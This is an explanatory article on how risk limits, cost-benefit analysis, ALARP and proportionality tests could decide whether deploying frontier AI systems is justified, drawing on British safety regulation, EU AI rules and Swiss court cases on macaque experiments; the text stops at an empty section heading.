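# When the benefits of advanced AI systems justify the risks of deploying them

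## Risk, benefit and the decision to deploy

The risk-benefit question in AI governance is when a society, regulator or company may deploy a dangerous AI system because of the good it does. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The abilities that make these systems useful can also cause harm through misuse, error or actions that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers worked on the same question for nuclear power stations and chemical plants long before anyone raised it about AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

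Computer security shows why AI developers can't easily avoid weighing benefits against risks. A system that finds flaws in software helps maintainers repair them, but it also helps attackers exploit any flaws they learn of first. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices, lists writing code to exploit software vulnerabilities among the dangerous capabilities to test for. But requests to examine a program for weaknesses look much the same whether they come from defenders or attackers, so a safeguard that refuses them turns away both. In several 2026 releases, AI developers had to decide how much legitimate defensive use to give up.

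### Risk, benefit and expected value

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the flaw-finding system. Harm is injury to people or damage to things they value, as when a hospital has to turn patients away because an attacker has locked its computers. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition of risk comes from the safety guideline ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside a wider one from ISO 31000, a standard for managing organisations of every kind. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes chances of gain as well as loss. The paper gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI because the guideline puts the protection of human life first. The narrower definition also keeps risk separate from benefit, which is necessary for asking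 whether the benefit justifies the risk.

Safeguards seldom eliminate a risk. A decision-maker has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The UK government recommends reassessing it after the safeguards are added, since those a developer chose in advance may turn out to be too weak.

A benefit is any improvement, financial or otherwise, that the system brings to somebody. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, includes peace of mind, satisfaction and the reduction of other risks. Safety engineers already trade risks against each other in this way. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle that these engineers call "globally at least equivalent", which allows a new risk if equal or greater risk reductions elsewhere offset it.

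An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that a year's use of the flaw-finding system would let defenders prevent $200 million of damage, and that there is a 1 per cent probability that attackers use it for an attack costing $5 billion. The expected value of releasing it is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In millions of dollars:

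0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × (200 − 5,000) = 198 − 48 = 150

Now the developer adds a filter. It halves the probability of the attack, but it also refuses some defenders, and the benefit drops to $160 million:

0.995 × 160 + 0.005 × (160 − 5,000) = 159.2 − 24.2 = 135

The filtered system is safer but worse by this measure. The filter halves the probability of the attack, which saves $25 million in expected damage, so it is worth having only if it costs defenders less than that.

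Real decisions rarely come with such figures. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no historical record from which to estimate the probability that people lose control of an AI system, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to quantify. They also warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Even where the figures are sound, an expected value treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million, though a country that could easily absorb a $50 million loss might have good reason to fear losing $5 billion.

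### What deploying a system means

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use, usually in steps. The developer's own staff use it first. Selected outsiders may follow, such as security firms whose identity the developer has checked. The developer may then let anyone use the system through an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The last step is to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, which is now called an open-weight model.

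Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside can use them, and for some purposes people treat this as a stage before deployment. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. Some researchers they cite suspect that many companies have no proper procedure for this. Keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. The UK government points out that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because someone could steal the weights, and a developer cannot control a stolen copy any more than a published one.

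The steps differ in how much a developer can undo. A developer can close an API, suspend a customer or withdraw a system from its own staff. The UK government therefore recommends small-scale or reversible forms of deployment before large-scale or irreversible ones, so that a developer can notice harm while it is still small. But closing an API does not repair a computer network that an attacker has already wrecked, and it takes the system away from customers who depend on it. For this reason, the government also suggests warning customers in advance that they may lose some access.

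If a developer misjudges a system that runs on its own computers, the damage can continue until someone closes access. Nobody can recall published weights from thousands of private machines, and users may be able to strip out the safeguards or train new and dangerous capabilities into the model. The UK government nevertheless grants that open models bring researchers significant benefits, including for work on AI safety, and that these may in some cases outweigh the risks.

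Modification means changing a system after its training, for instance by training it further on new material or by adding or removing a safeguard. The UK government suggests a new risk assessment after further training and after other substantial changes, such as giving a model access to tools or plug-ins. A model that can run programs and reach the internet might use a software flaw to carry out a break-in, when it could otherwise only describe the flaw to a person. A decision to deploy therefore applies to a particular version in a particular setting, and it may not hold for the next version.

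### Three forms of rule

A rule for deciding whether to deploy an advanced AI system can take one of three forms. It can set a limit on risk alone, weigh the risk against the benefit, or impose a constraint, which forbids an action however large the benefit.

Other industries already use risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues mention that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In Fischhoff's example, an environmental regulator might limit the risk of death from a factory's emissions to one in a million for a person who lives at the fence for seventy years. He sees the appeal of this approach because the regulator settles the question of values once, when it sets the limit. Designers then have a clear target, and technical staff can check compliance without making political and ethical decisions case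 by case. A developer that wanted such a rule for the flaw-finding system might refuse any release with more than a 0.1 per cent probability of damage above $1 billion. That would rule out both versions in the example, with and without the filter, regardless of the $150 million of expected value.

Fischhoff also objects to setting a single fixed limit on risk. Such a limit does not distinguish between a middle-aged worker who chose to live beside a factory for cheap housing and a short commute, and a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the factory came. Both face the same risk, but only the worker chose it in return for a benefit. Fischhoff argues that no reasonable person would run their private life by one fixed level of risk, and that a reasonable society should not apply one to all its technologies.

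Weighing answers this objection by taking the benefits into account. The decision-maker compares the system's likely benefits to people with its likely harms to them, and may permit a high risk if the gain is large enough. In the example, comparing expected values alone would favour release without the filter. But the decision-maker can also give extra weight to disasters, or count only certain interests as reasons, as a balancing test in Swiss law does. In every version of weighing, a larger benefit can in principle justify a larger risk.

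A constraint does not allow greater benefits to justify more risk. It may apply to a kind of act as well as to a level of risk. Many people hold, for example, that one may not experiment on a person against her will, however many patients the results would cure. A constraint differs from a strict limit, which can still depend on benefits. A regulator that chose a limit of one in a million over one in ten million may well have had benefits in mind, and it could relax the limit if the factory's product became more valuable. Someone who treats consent as a constraint has no such figure to relax. A society can also combine these forms, for example by weighing risk against benefit in ordinary cases and forbidding a few things outright.

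### From tolerated risk to acceptable risk

A system is safe if its risk is low, whatever good it does. A risk is acceptable if people are prepared to live with it. A deployment is justified if the reasons for it are good enough. A surgeon can be justified in performing an operation that is far from safe. People's acceptance of a risk justifies very little if they accept it only because they have misjudged it or have no alternative.

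Whether people accept a risk also depends on the alternatives. Fischhoff argues that people choose between courses of action and never accept or reject a risk by itself. A driver takes on extra danger to overtake a slow car, but may put off the journey home until well after the bars have closed if waiting is little trouble. He therefore thinks it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk". He notes that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses the term "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off is available.

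A 1969 paper in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, was largely responsible for bringing the question of how a whole society should strike this balance into public policy. Starr tried to infer the answer from people's behaviour. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that his method assumed society had reached a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error. Accident statistics and economic data would therefore reveal which trade-offs it accepted. From figures on mining wages, car travel, aviation, electric power and other activities, he concluded that acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as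 skiing, as from involuntary ones. Within about a decade, the 96th U.S. Congress spent two days on how to balance risks against benefits in science and technology. The organisers had planned for about 100 people, and well over 150 came on the first morning.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed Starr's data using his own method and concluded that the results depended too heavily on assumptions and on how the data were handled. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. Starr's curve for involuntary activities used four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit figure. Without it, the other three gave roughly a sixth power. The cubic relationship between risk and miners' wages became linear after subtracting the $2.00 an hour that a miner would have earned for work without special danger. The results also depended on how benefits were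 priced. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave at most about $100.

Even with more accurate data, Starr's method would still have assumed that people find acceptable the risks they put up with. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and stated what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They rated most existing risks as too high, and their ratings of current risk bore little systematic relation to their ratings of benefit. This was a small and unusual group, but Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys also found people dissatisfied with current levels of risk. If so, many people lived with the balance Starr measured without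 endorsing it. The surveys did support him on one point, that people will tolerate more risk from an activity they consider highly beneficial. They also showed that many factors matter besides whether a risk is voluntary, including how familiar and controllable it is, whether it could end in catastrophe and how fairly it is spread.

Starr claimed less for his paper than his readers did. In a 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the paper in a newspaper column, he wrote that he had wanted to describe the historical balance between benefit and risk and had not tried to advocate criteria of social value. On that reading, the paper leaves open which risks a society ought to accept.

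Fischhoff later proposed that a technology has an acceptable level of risk if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasted this with cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses across the population and can approve a technology that makes some people miserable. His standard is much harder to meet. The flaw-finding system has an expected net benefit of $150 million, but a small firm that never used it, gained nothing from the repairs and faces a higher chance of a break-in could reasonably call the system's risk unacceptable.

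## Fixed limits, cost-benefit tests and the duty to reduce risk

Some people and businesses, like the small firm in the flaw-finding example, bear a technology's risks and gain nothing from it. Regulators of dangerous industries often protect them by capping the risk anyone may have to bear. They also use cost-benefit analysis, which compares only total costs and benefits. British regulators also enforce a duty to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. Applying these rules to the same AI system can lead to three different conclusions.

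### Fixed limits on risk

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explained its limits on risk by sorting risks into three regions. If a risk is unacceptable, the activity has to stop whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. If a risk is tolerable, people put up with it for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator assesses it properly, reviews it from time to time and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. If a risk is broadly acceptable, HSE does not usually ask the operator to reduce it further.

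The boundaries between these regions are set by a person's yearly probability of death. A risk becomes unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear it "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits rarely have any effect. It based those limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries have far lower risks. In British construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000.

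A limit on each person's risk can miss a disaster that is unlikely to kill any particular person but might kill many people at once. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. An AI system differs from a chemical works even more than a dam does, so a regulator could not simply apply the same figure to AI.

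*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes limits of this type for AI. A risk threshold is the level above which a risk is too high. For example, a system might not be allowed to raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which describe an ability that makes a system too risky without further precautions, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

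A system's capabilities are only a proxy for its risk. The same capability is more dangerous if anyone can use the system than if only ten vetted security firms can, and more dangerous if hospitals have not patched their software. But a developer can test for a capability, whereas it can only estimate how often criminals will succeed with it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much risk it would accept, then works out roughly which capabilities would bring the system to that level, and for now bases its decisions mainly on those capabilities. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that these could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable.

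### Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life

In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst converts every effect of a decision into money and picks the option with the highest expected net benefit. For an AI system, the options might be to keep it off the market, deploy it as it is or deploy it with a safeguard. The flaw-finding example was easy to calculate because all its effects were already in dollars. When a system can save or end lives, the analyst also needs a dollar value for a change in the risk of death.

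Economists call this price the value of a statistical life, and HSE calls it the value of preventing a fatality. It comes from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, and is neither the value of any actual person's life nor the compensation a court would award for a death. Suppose the average person would pay £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. A group of 100,000 such people would pay £1 million between them, and on average the reduction would prevent one death in the group. HSE used this figure of £1 million in 2001, and doubled it for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

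The timing of a death also affects the cost-benefit calculation. HSE discounted future costs and benefits by 6 per cent a year, since people prefer to have benefits sooner and pay later. It raised the value of safety by 4 per cent a year, because people value safety more as they grow richer. Together, these adjustments made preventing a death twenty years from now worth about two thirds as much as preventing one today. HSE accepted that they may need rethinking for effects in the distant future.

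### As low as reasonably practicable

The meaning of the duty to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes largely from a 1949 English court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. In the passage that HSE quotes from the case law, the judge weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a sacrifice only somewhat greater than the risk does not justify leaving it out.

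HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a calculation. The operator of a site divides the estimated cost of a precaution by the estimated value of the reduction in risk. If the result is above a number called the disproportion factor, the operator need not take the precaution. Otherwise the operator takes it and goes on to the next. A factor of 1 would make this an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP uses a higher factor, which rises with the risk.

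HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. Its nuclear inspectors start from the factors HSE gave the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Most operators never have to do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice regardless of the estimated risk, so a machine with dangerous moving parts needs a guard even if someone uses it for only a few minutes. The calculation matters most for new hazards, where there is little good practice to follow.

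### One case under three rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules can differ. An AI system that helps doctors and medical researchers saves 200 lives a year. It also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone misuses it in a way that kills 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. A safeguard costing $500 million a year would halve that chance. The value of a statistical life is $13 million, and the system has no other costs or benefits.

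| Each year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of the event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of the safeguard | none | $500 million |
| Expected net benefit | $2,470 million | $2,035 million |

Cost-benefit analysis favours deploying the system without the safeguard. The safeguard costs $500 million and prevents 5 expected deaths, worth $65 million at $13 million each. Deploying with the safeguard would still be much better than not deploying at all, but $435 million worse than deploying without it.

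ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 requires the safeguard, because its $500 million cost is only about 7.7 times its $65 million benefit. The developer would have to pay up to $650 million for it. With the factor of 3 that HSE's nuclear inspectors use for workers, the developer would have to pay at most $195 million, so it could leave the safeguard out.

A fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance of such an event forbids deployment, because even with the safeguard the chance is five times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to cut the original risk to a tenth, even if the system saved 2,000 lives a year.

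The last result depends heavily on how the regulator words the limit. In a country of 70 million people who all face the same danger, 10 expected deaths a year give each person an annual risk of 1 in 7 million, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. The system would also pass HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people or more, since its annual accident risk of 1 in 10,000 is below the limit of 1 in 5,000. But 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times that 50-death threshold. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, which is one common way of extending such a criterion, the limit for 100,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million a year, and the system's risk is 1,000 times higher.

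### Objections to the three rules

A fixed limit gives everyone the same protection, including people who get nothing from the system. But in the invented case, the limit rules out a deployment that, with the safeguard, would save 200 lives a year and lead to about 5 expected deaths from misuse, so about 195 more people die each year. HSE adds that limits often lead assessors to assume the worst case, so they overestimate risks and spend too much on reducing them.

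Defenders of limits can answer that expected value may understate a catastrophe, as with the $5 billion attack. If 100,000 people die at once, hospitals and public order may also collapse, and the calculation leaves that out. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 may also be wrong. If the true chance is above 1 in 500, the system without the safeguard kills more people than it saves on average. If the developer reduces the estimated risk to 1 in 100,000, the true chance would have to be more than 200 times the estimate for the same to be true. This margin for error is a good reason for a strict limit when estimates are poor, though the developer still needs an estimate to show that it has met the limit.

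Cost-benefit analysis also considers what the money spent on a safeguard could achieve elsewhere. If health programmes can save a life for $13 million, the $500 million would save about 38 people through those programmes, compared with 5 through the safeguard. A rule that requires the safeguard may therefore lead to more deaths overall, at least if the money would otherwise have gone to those programmes.

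The main objection to cost-benefit analysis is that it sets no upper limit on risk. If the medical system saved 2,000 lives a year, the analysis would justify deploying it as long as the chance of the event was below 1 in 50 a year. At 1 in 50, a person could expect at least one such event in their lifetime. HSE holds that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the harm is too likely, or because it would be too extreme however unlikely. The objection is even stronger for cost-benefit models in which AI might cause human extinction.

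An analyst can reply by giving extra weight to deaths in a disaster. If each of them counts as much as eight ordinary deaths, the safeguard in the invented case is worth $520 million and passes the test. But the value of a statistical life comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it doesn't measure how much worse it is for 100,000 people to die together. Somebody has to choose the weight, and that choice can decide the result. HSE deals with this by letting cost-benefit analysis inform its decisions but not determine them.

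ALARP puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. It also gives the developer a reason to keep reducing risk after a system has met a limit, which a fixed limit alone would not do. Its main weakness is that nobody can say exactly when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. In the invented case, changing the factor from 10 to 3 reverses the result. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the British nuclear industry, recognises that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, which concerns Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the guidance on gross disproportion among things to refine.

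HSE answers that the right factor depends on the danger, so inspectors have to judge case by case, and that good practice settles most cases anyway. The second point helps AI developers less than it helps factory owners, because good practice in AI development is young and changes quickly. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the principles of its three-region framework.

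ALARP has a further problem when a safeguard leads to deaths as well as costing money. Suppose the safeguard in the invented case also makes the system refuse some legitimate medical questions, so that the system saves 190 people a year instead of 200. The safeguard then leads to 10 deaths while preventing an expected 5. If the developer counts those 10 deaths as a cost of $13 million each, the total cost is $630 million, or 9.7 times the benefit. That is still below 10, so ALARP would require a safeguard that leads to more deaths than it prevents. Comparing lives with lives first, and applying the disproportion factor only to money, fixes this. AI developers would need this correction more than most, since their filters, like the one on the flaw-finding system, often refuse legitimate users.

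HSE combines the three rules. It sets a fixed limit on risk, and below that limit it relies mainly on weighing costs against benefits, giving extra weight to safety. In the invented case, a combined rule would still forbid the system if the limit were 1 in 100,000, but would permit it with the safeguard if the limit were 1 in 10,000.

### How AI governance uses these rules

Current rules for AI mostly take the form of fixed limits, though few are numerical. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers compare the risks of their most capable models with risk acceptance criteria. The Code sets no numerical limit, and developers define these criteria themselves. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers may express their risk estimates in words,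 such as "moderate", or as ranges of probability and of damage in euros.

The Code also requires a safety margin between the estimated risk and the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The margin has to allow for changes after the assessment, such as new abilities, for tests that missed some of what the model can do, and for users who get round the safeguards. A developer with a limit of 1 in 100,000 might, for instance, deploy only if its estimate is below 1 in 200,000. If the risk is too high, the developer has to either add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold or withdraw it. A developer that goes ahead has to give its reasons in a report on the model.

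*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the final version of the Code, reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened them to prepare a common standard for sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards fixed in advance for each tier. In the report's illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable, while for fairly insignificant harm the figures might be 85 and 95 per cent. The report recommends using numbers for risks that experts can model reasonably well, such as cyberattacks. For others, such as damage to fundamental rights, it suggests describing harmful scenarios and judging how far each has come true.

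Caputo and colleagues discuss two ways of choosing the safeguards. A regulator could give each developer a risk budget, which limits its total risk, and let it find the cheapest way to stay within that limit. This would encourage developers to invent better and cheaper safeguards. The regulator could instead prescribe particular safeguards whatever they cost. HSE objects to such rules in general because, taken literally, they would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. But the Oxford report says they may be preferable while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust developers to balance cost and risk properly. It suggests that protection against the theft of model weights might be worth requiring at any cost. The report adds that some extremely capable systems may be unacceptable whatever safeguards they have, since attackers can still remove or get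 round many of them.

The report says that a decision should also consider the benefits people lose if a system isn't released, and that these might even justify releasing a high-risk system. But because the benefits are so hard to measure, it recommends concentrating on risk for now. This makes sense as a temporary rule for a risk near the limit of what a society could survive. For more ordinary risks it has a drawback, because leaving a benefit out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

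It is still unclear where the limits should lie. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, notes in its survey *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that developers' thresholds vary. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, consider it an open question which thresholds are appropriate. American aviation, by contrast, has a settled limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

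In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues list the criteria for accepting risk among the unsolved problems of AI risk management. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which makes it hard to say how much harm a given safeguard prevents. Some developers would stop development or release when a system reaches a threshold, while others would introduce stronger protections. Many leave out the safety margin. There is also no agreed way to add up different risks, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a system whose other risks are all low.

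The review also questions the use of cost-benefit analysis for AI, because the method handles deep uncertainty and unquantifiable harms poorly. One alternative it mentions is robust decision making, which climate planners use to test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. In the invented medical case, such a test would show that the safeguard pays for itself under the ordinary cost-benefit rule if the true chance of the event is above about 1 in 1,300 a year. A developer that could not rule out a chance that high would have a reason to buy the safeguard, even though its best estimate implies that the safeguard is not worth the money. Ziosi and colleagues caution that hardly anyone has tried such methods on frontier AI.

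Someone also has to choose the limit, the price of a life or the disproportion factor. Caputo and colleagues report that AI companies mostly make these choices themselves, because they have the technical knowledge and regulators have not stepped in. But competition pushes the companies to cut corners, most strongly on the most capable systems, which pose the most risk. Caputo and colleagues therefore argue that governments should decide, after public debate, how much risk a society accepts.

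## Tests that weigh harm against a list of legitimate interests

A legislature can list in advance the purposes that may justify a harm, and leave officials or courts to weigh the harm against those purposes in each case. Laws of this kind govern genetically modified animals, experiments on monkeys and live facial recognition. Data protection law applies a looser version to the training of AI models. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, these laws do not require anyone to put a price on the harm or the benefit.

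### Article 8 of the Swiss Gene Technology Act

In 1992 the Swiss added the dignity of living beings to their constitution. The current text (Swiss Confederation, 1999) requires the Confederation to take account of this dignity when it makes laws about the genetic material of animals, plants and other organisms. Lena Hehemann, in *The Protection of the Dignity of Laboratory Animals in Switzerland*, describes it as a value that living beings have in themselves, whether or not they can feel anything. Other interests can outweigh this dignity, although she argues that it has a core that no interest can outweigh.

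Article 8 of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 21 March 2003 on Non-Human Gene Technology* (2003), the Gene Technology Act for short, turns this idea into a test. Nobody may violate the dignity of an animal or plant by modifying its genes. A modification violates it if it substantially harms properties, functions or habits typical of the species, unless "overriding legitimate interests" justify the harm. An authority compares the severity of the harm with the significance of the interests, case by case, and allows for the difference between animals and plants. The Act lists six interests:

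- human and animal health
- a secure food supply
- reducing harm to the environment
- preserving and improving environmental conditions
- a substantial economic, social or environmental benefit for society
- increasing knowledge

The words "in particular" introduce the list, so an authority can also accept an interest that is not on it. The same words introduce the definition of a violation, so harming species-typical features is only one way to violate dignity. Swiss animal protection law also recognises others, such as humiliating an animal or treating it too much as a mere instrument.

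Suppose a company modifies hens to grow up blind, because blind hens peck each other less in crowded barns. Sight is a function typical of hens, so losing it is a substantial harm. The company might argue that the change prevents injuries and makes eggs cheaper, citing animal health and economic benefit as legitimate interests. The authority would have to judge how much these gains matter. It could also point out that farmers can reduce pecking by giving hens more room.

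In this case the company would fail before any weighing began, because cheaper eggs are not a permitted purpose. Article 9 of the Act, quoted in *Genetic Technology and Food Safety*, allows people to produce and market genetically modified vertebrates only for research, therapy or diagnostics in human or veterinary medicine. The Swiss legislature thus used an open list for animals and plants in general and added a closed list for vertebrates.

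Article 8 also lets the government exempt some modifications from individual weighing. Hehemann describes a similar shortcut in animal protection law for breeding genetically modified laboratory animals. The federal veterinary office weighs a breeding method once, in advance, and anyone who uses an approved method follows a simpler procedure. If the animals turn out to suffer, the facility's manager must report it within two weeks of establishing the strain, and a commission then weighs that breeding line individually. This saves work, but it relies on reports from managers who may prefer to avoid the extra scrutiny. Inspections, at least one a year, reduce the risk that suffering goes unreported.

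### Two experiments on macaques

On 7 October 2009, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court decided two cases in which brain researchers in Zurich wanted to experiment on rhesus macaques. According to *Tierversuche* (Sprecher, 2010), this was the first time anyone had stopped disputed animal experiments in Switzerland through the courts. The judges applied an older animal protection ordinance and cited Article 8 only in support, but the ordinance's test was much the same. It prohibited experiments that caused pain, suffering or harm disproportionate to the knowledge they promised.

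In the Bundesgericht's *BGE 135 II 405* (2009), researchers wanted to study how the visual system learns. They planned to attach head holders to the skulls of four macaques and implant chambers for electrodes. For about a year, the monkeys would sit through sessions of up to four hours with their heads fixed in place, pulling a lever to show which way a line on a screen had shifted. To get the monkeys to cooperate, the researchers would reward correct answers with drops of diluted fruit juice and deny them free access to water on test days. At the end, the researchers would kill the monkeys to examine their brains.

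The researchers argued that basic research needed no further justification, so nobody should ask whether it had a practical use. The judges replied that if new knowledge always took priority, there would be no point in requiring a licence. The constitution protects both research and animals, and neither ranks above the other, so an authority has to weigh the two interests in each case. Protecting human life and health weighs more than understanding basic life processes. The researchers hoped to help stroke patients eventually, which counted in their favour, but the judges considered the clinical benefit extremely uncertain.

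Swiss authorities grade the burden on laboratory animals from 0 to 3. The Zurich health authority had put this experiment in grade 3, and the judges agreed that it belonged there, or at least in grade 2. They did not think a high burden and a fairly low benefit were enough to decide the case, because neither was a numerical quantity. They ruled against the experiment because macaques are so close to humans, genetically and in their senses, that the burden and the animals' dignity counted for more.

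The other experiment, in the Bundesgericht's *2C_422/2008 Urteil vom 7. Oktober 2009* (2009), compared the neocortex, the most recently evolved part of the brain's outer layer, in 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 macaques. Only the macaques were in dispute. The burden was in grade 2. The researchers wanted to develop a first comprehensive theory of the neocortex, but admitted that they could not do so within the three years of the licence and that many more experiments would have to follow. The judges therefore counted only the knowledge expected from this experiment, because otherwise they would have compared the benefits of a long series of experiments with the suffering caused by one. An AI developer would make that mistake if it credited a single model with everything that later models might achieve.

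The judges said explicitly that they were not banning all such experiments on primates. NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009) reports that the universities nevertheless complained of a massive competitive disadvantage. The president of Zurich's animal experiments commission expected that each application would now be properly weighed on its own.

Authorities can also lose in court if they refuse an experiment without adequate reasons. Sprecher mentions a comparable experiment on macaques in Bremen, which the local health authority rejected on ethical grounds. In *5 K 1274/09* (2010), the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen annulled the refusal and ordered a new decision. Sprecher reports that the court found the authority's reasons inadequate.

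### Proportionality and Alexy's account of weighing

The Swiss test is an application of proportionality, a principle that Prussian courts used in the nineteenth century to restrain the police. Courts in many countries now use it to review limits on rights. It has four steps:

1. The measure has a legitimate aim.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no milder means would achieve the aim equally well.
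4. It is proportionate in the narrow sense, meaning that the harm does not outweigh the gain.

The rules on animal experiments that Sprecher describes follow these steps closely. A military purpose is never legitimate. The method must be able to achieve the goal. The researcher must show that no animal-free method would work, and must choose the lowest suitable species, the fewest animals and the least distressing procedure. The authority weighs the remaining burden against the benefit only after the experiment meets these conditions.

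The third step rules out only harms that can be avoided without giving up any of the aim. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding system could halve the probability of an attack with an identity check that turned away no defenders. Releasing the system without the check would then create unnecessary risk. The filter in the earlier example does turn some defenders away, so the third step does not require it, and the developer has to defend its choice in the fourth step. ALARP is stricter because it can require a precaution whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

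The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the most influential account of the fourth step in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). He treats rights as principles that a state should realise as far as it can. When two principles conflict, the more a measure damages one, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. The Bundesgericht used a very similar rule for the macaques. Alexy grades both the damage and the importance as light, moderate or serious. For instance, making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their freedom to do business, while the health reasons are serious, so the warnings are clearly justified.

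In later work Alexy expressed this as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Here I₁ is the damage to the first principle and I₂ is the importance of satisfying the second. A light value counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. A₁ and A₂ are the principles' general weights, independent of the case. R₁ and R₂ measure the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side: 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. The first principle takes precedence if W is above 1, and the second does if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, neither takes precedence and the legislature or authority is free to choose.

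The judges did no such calculation, but the case of the 36 macaques shows how one would go. Research and animal protection have equal rank, so A₁ and A₂ cancel out. A burden in grade 2 is moderate and well established, which gives 2 × 1. A theory of the neocortex would be of serious importance, but the chance of getting it from this experiment was extremely uncertain, which gives 4 × ¼:

2 / 1 = 2

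Under this formula, the burden on the animals outweighs the benefit. If the researchers had shown that success was plausible, the benefit would have risen to 4 × ½, and the result would have been a tie. The formula shows how much the result depended on the evidence of benefit. But it settles the case on burden and benefit alone, whereas the judges also considered how close macaques are to humans before they decided. Someone also still has to judge whether a burden is moderate or a goal is serious.

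### Closed lists in the EU AI Act

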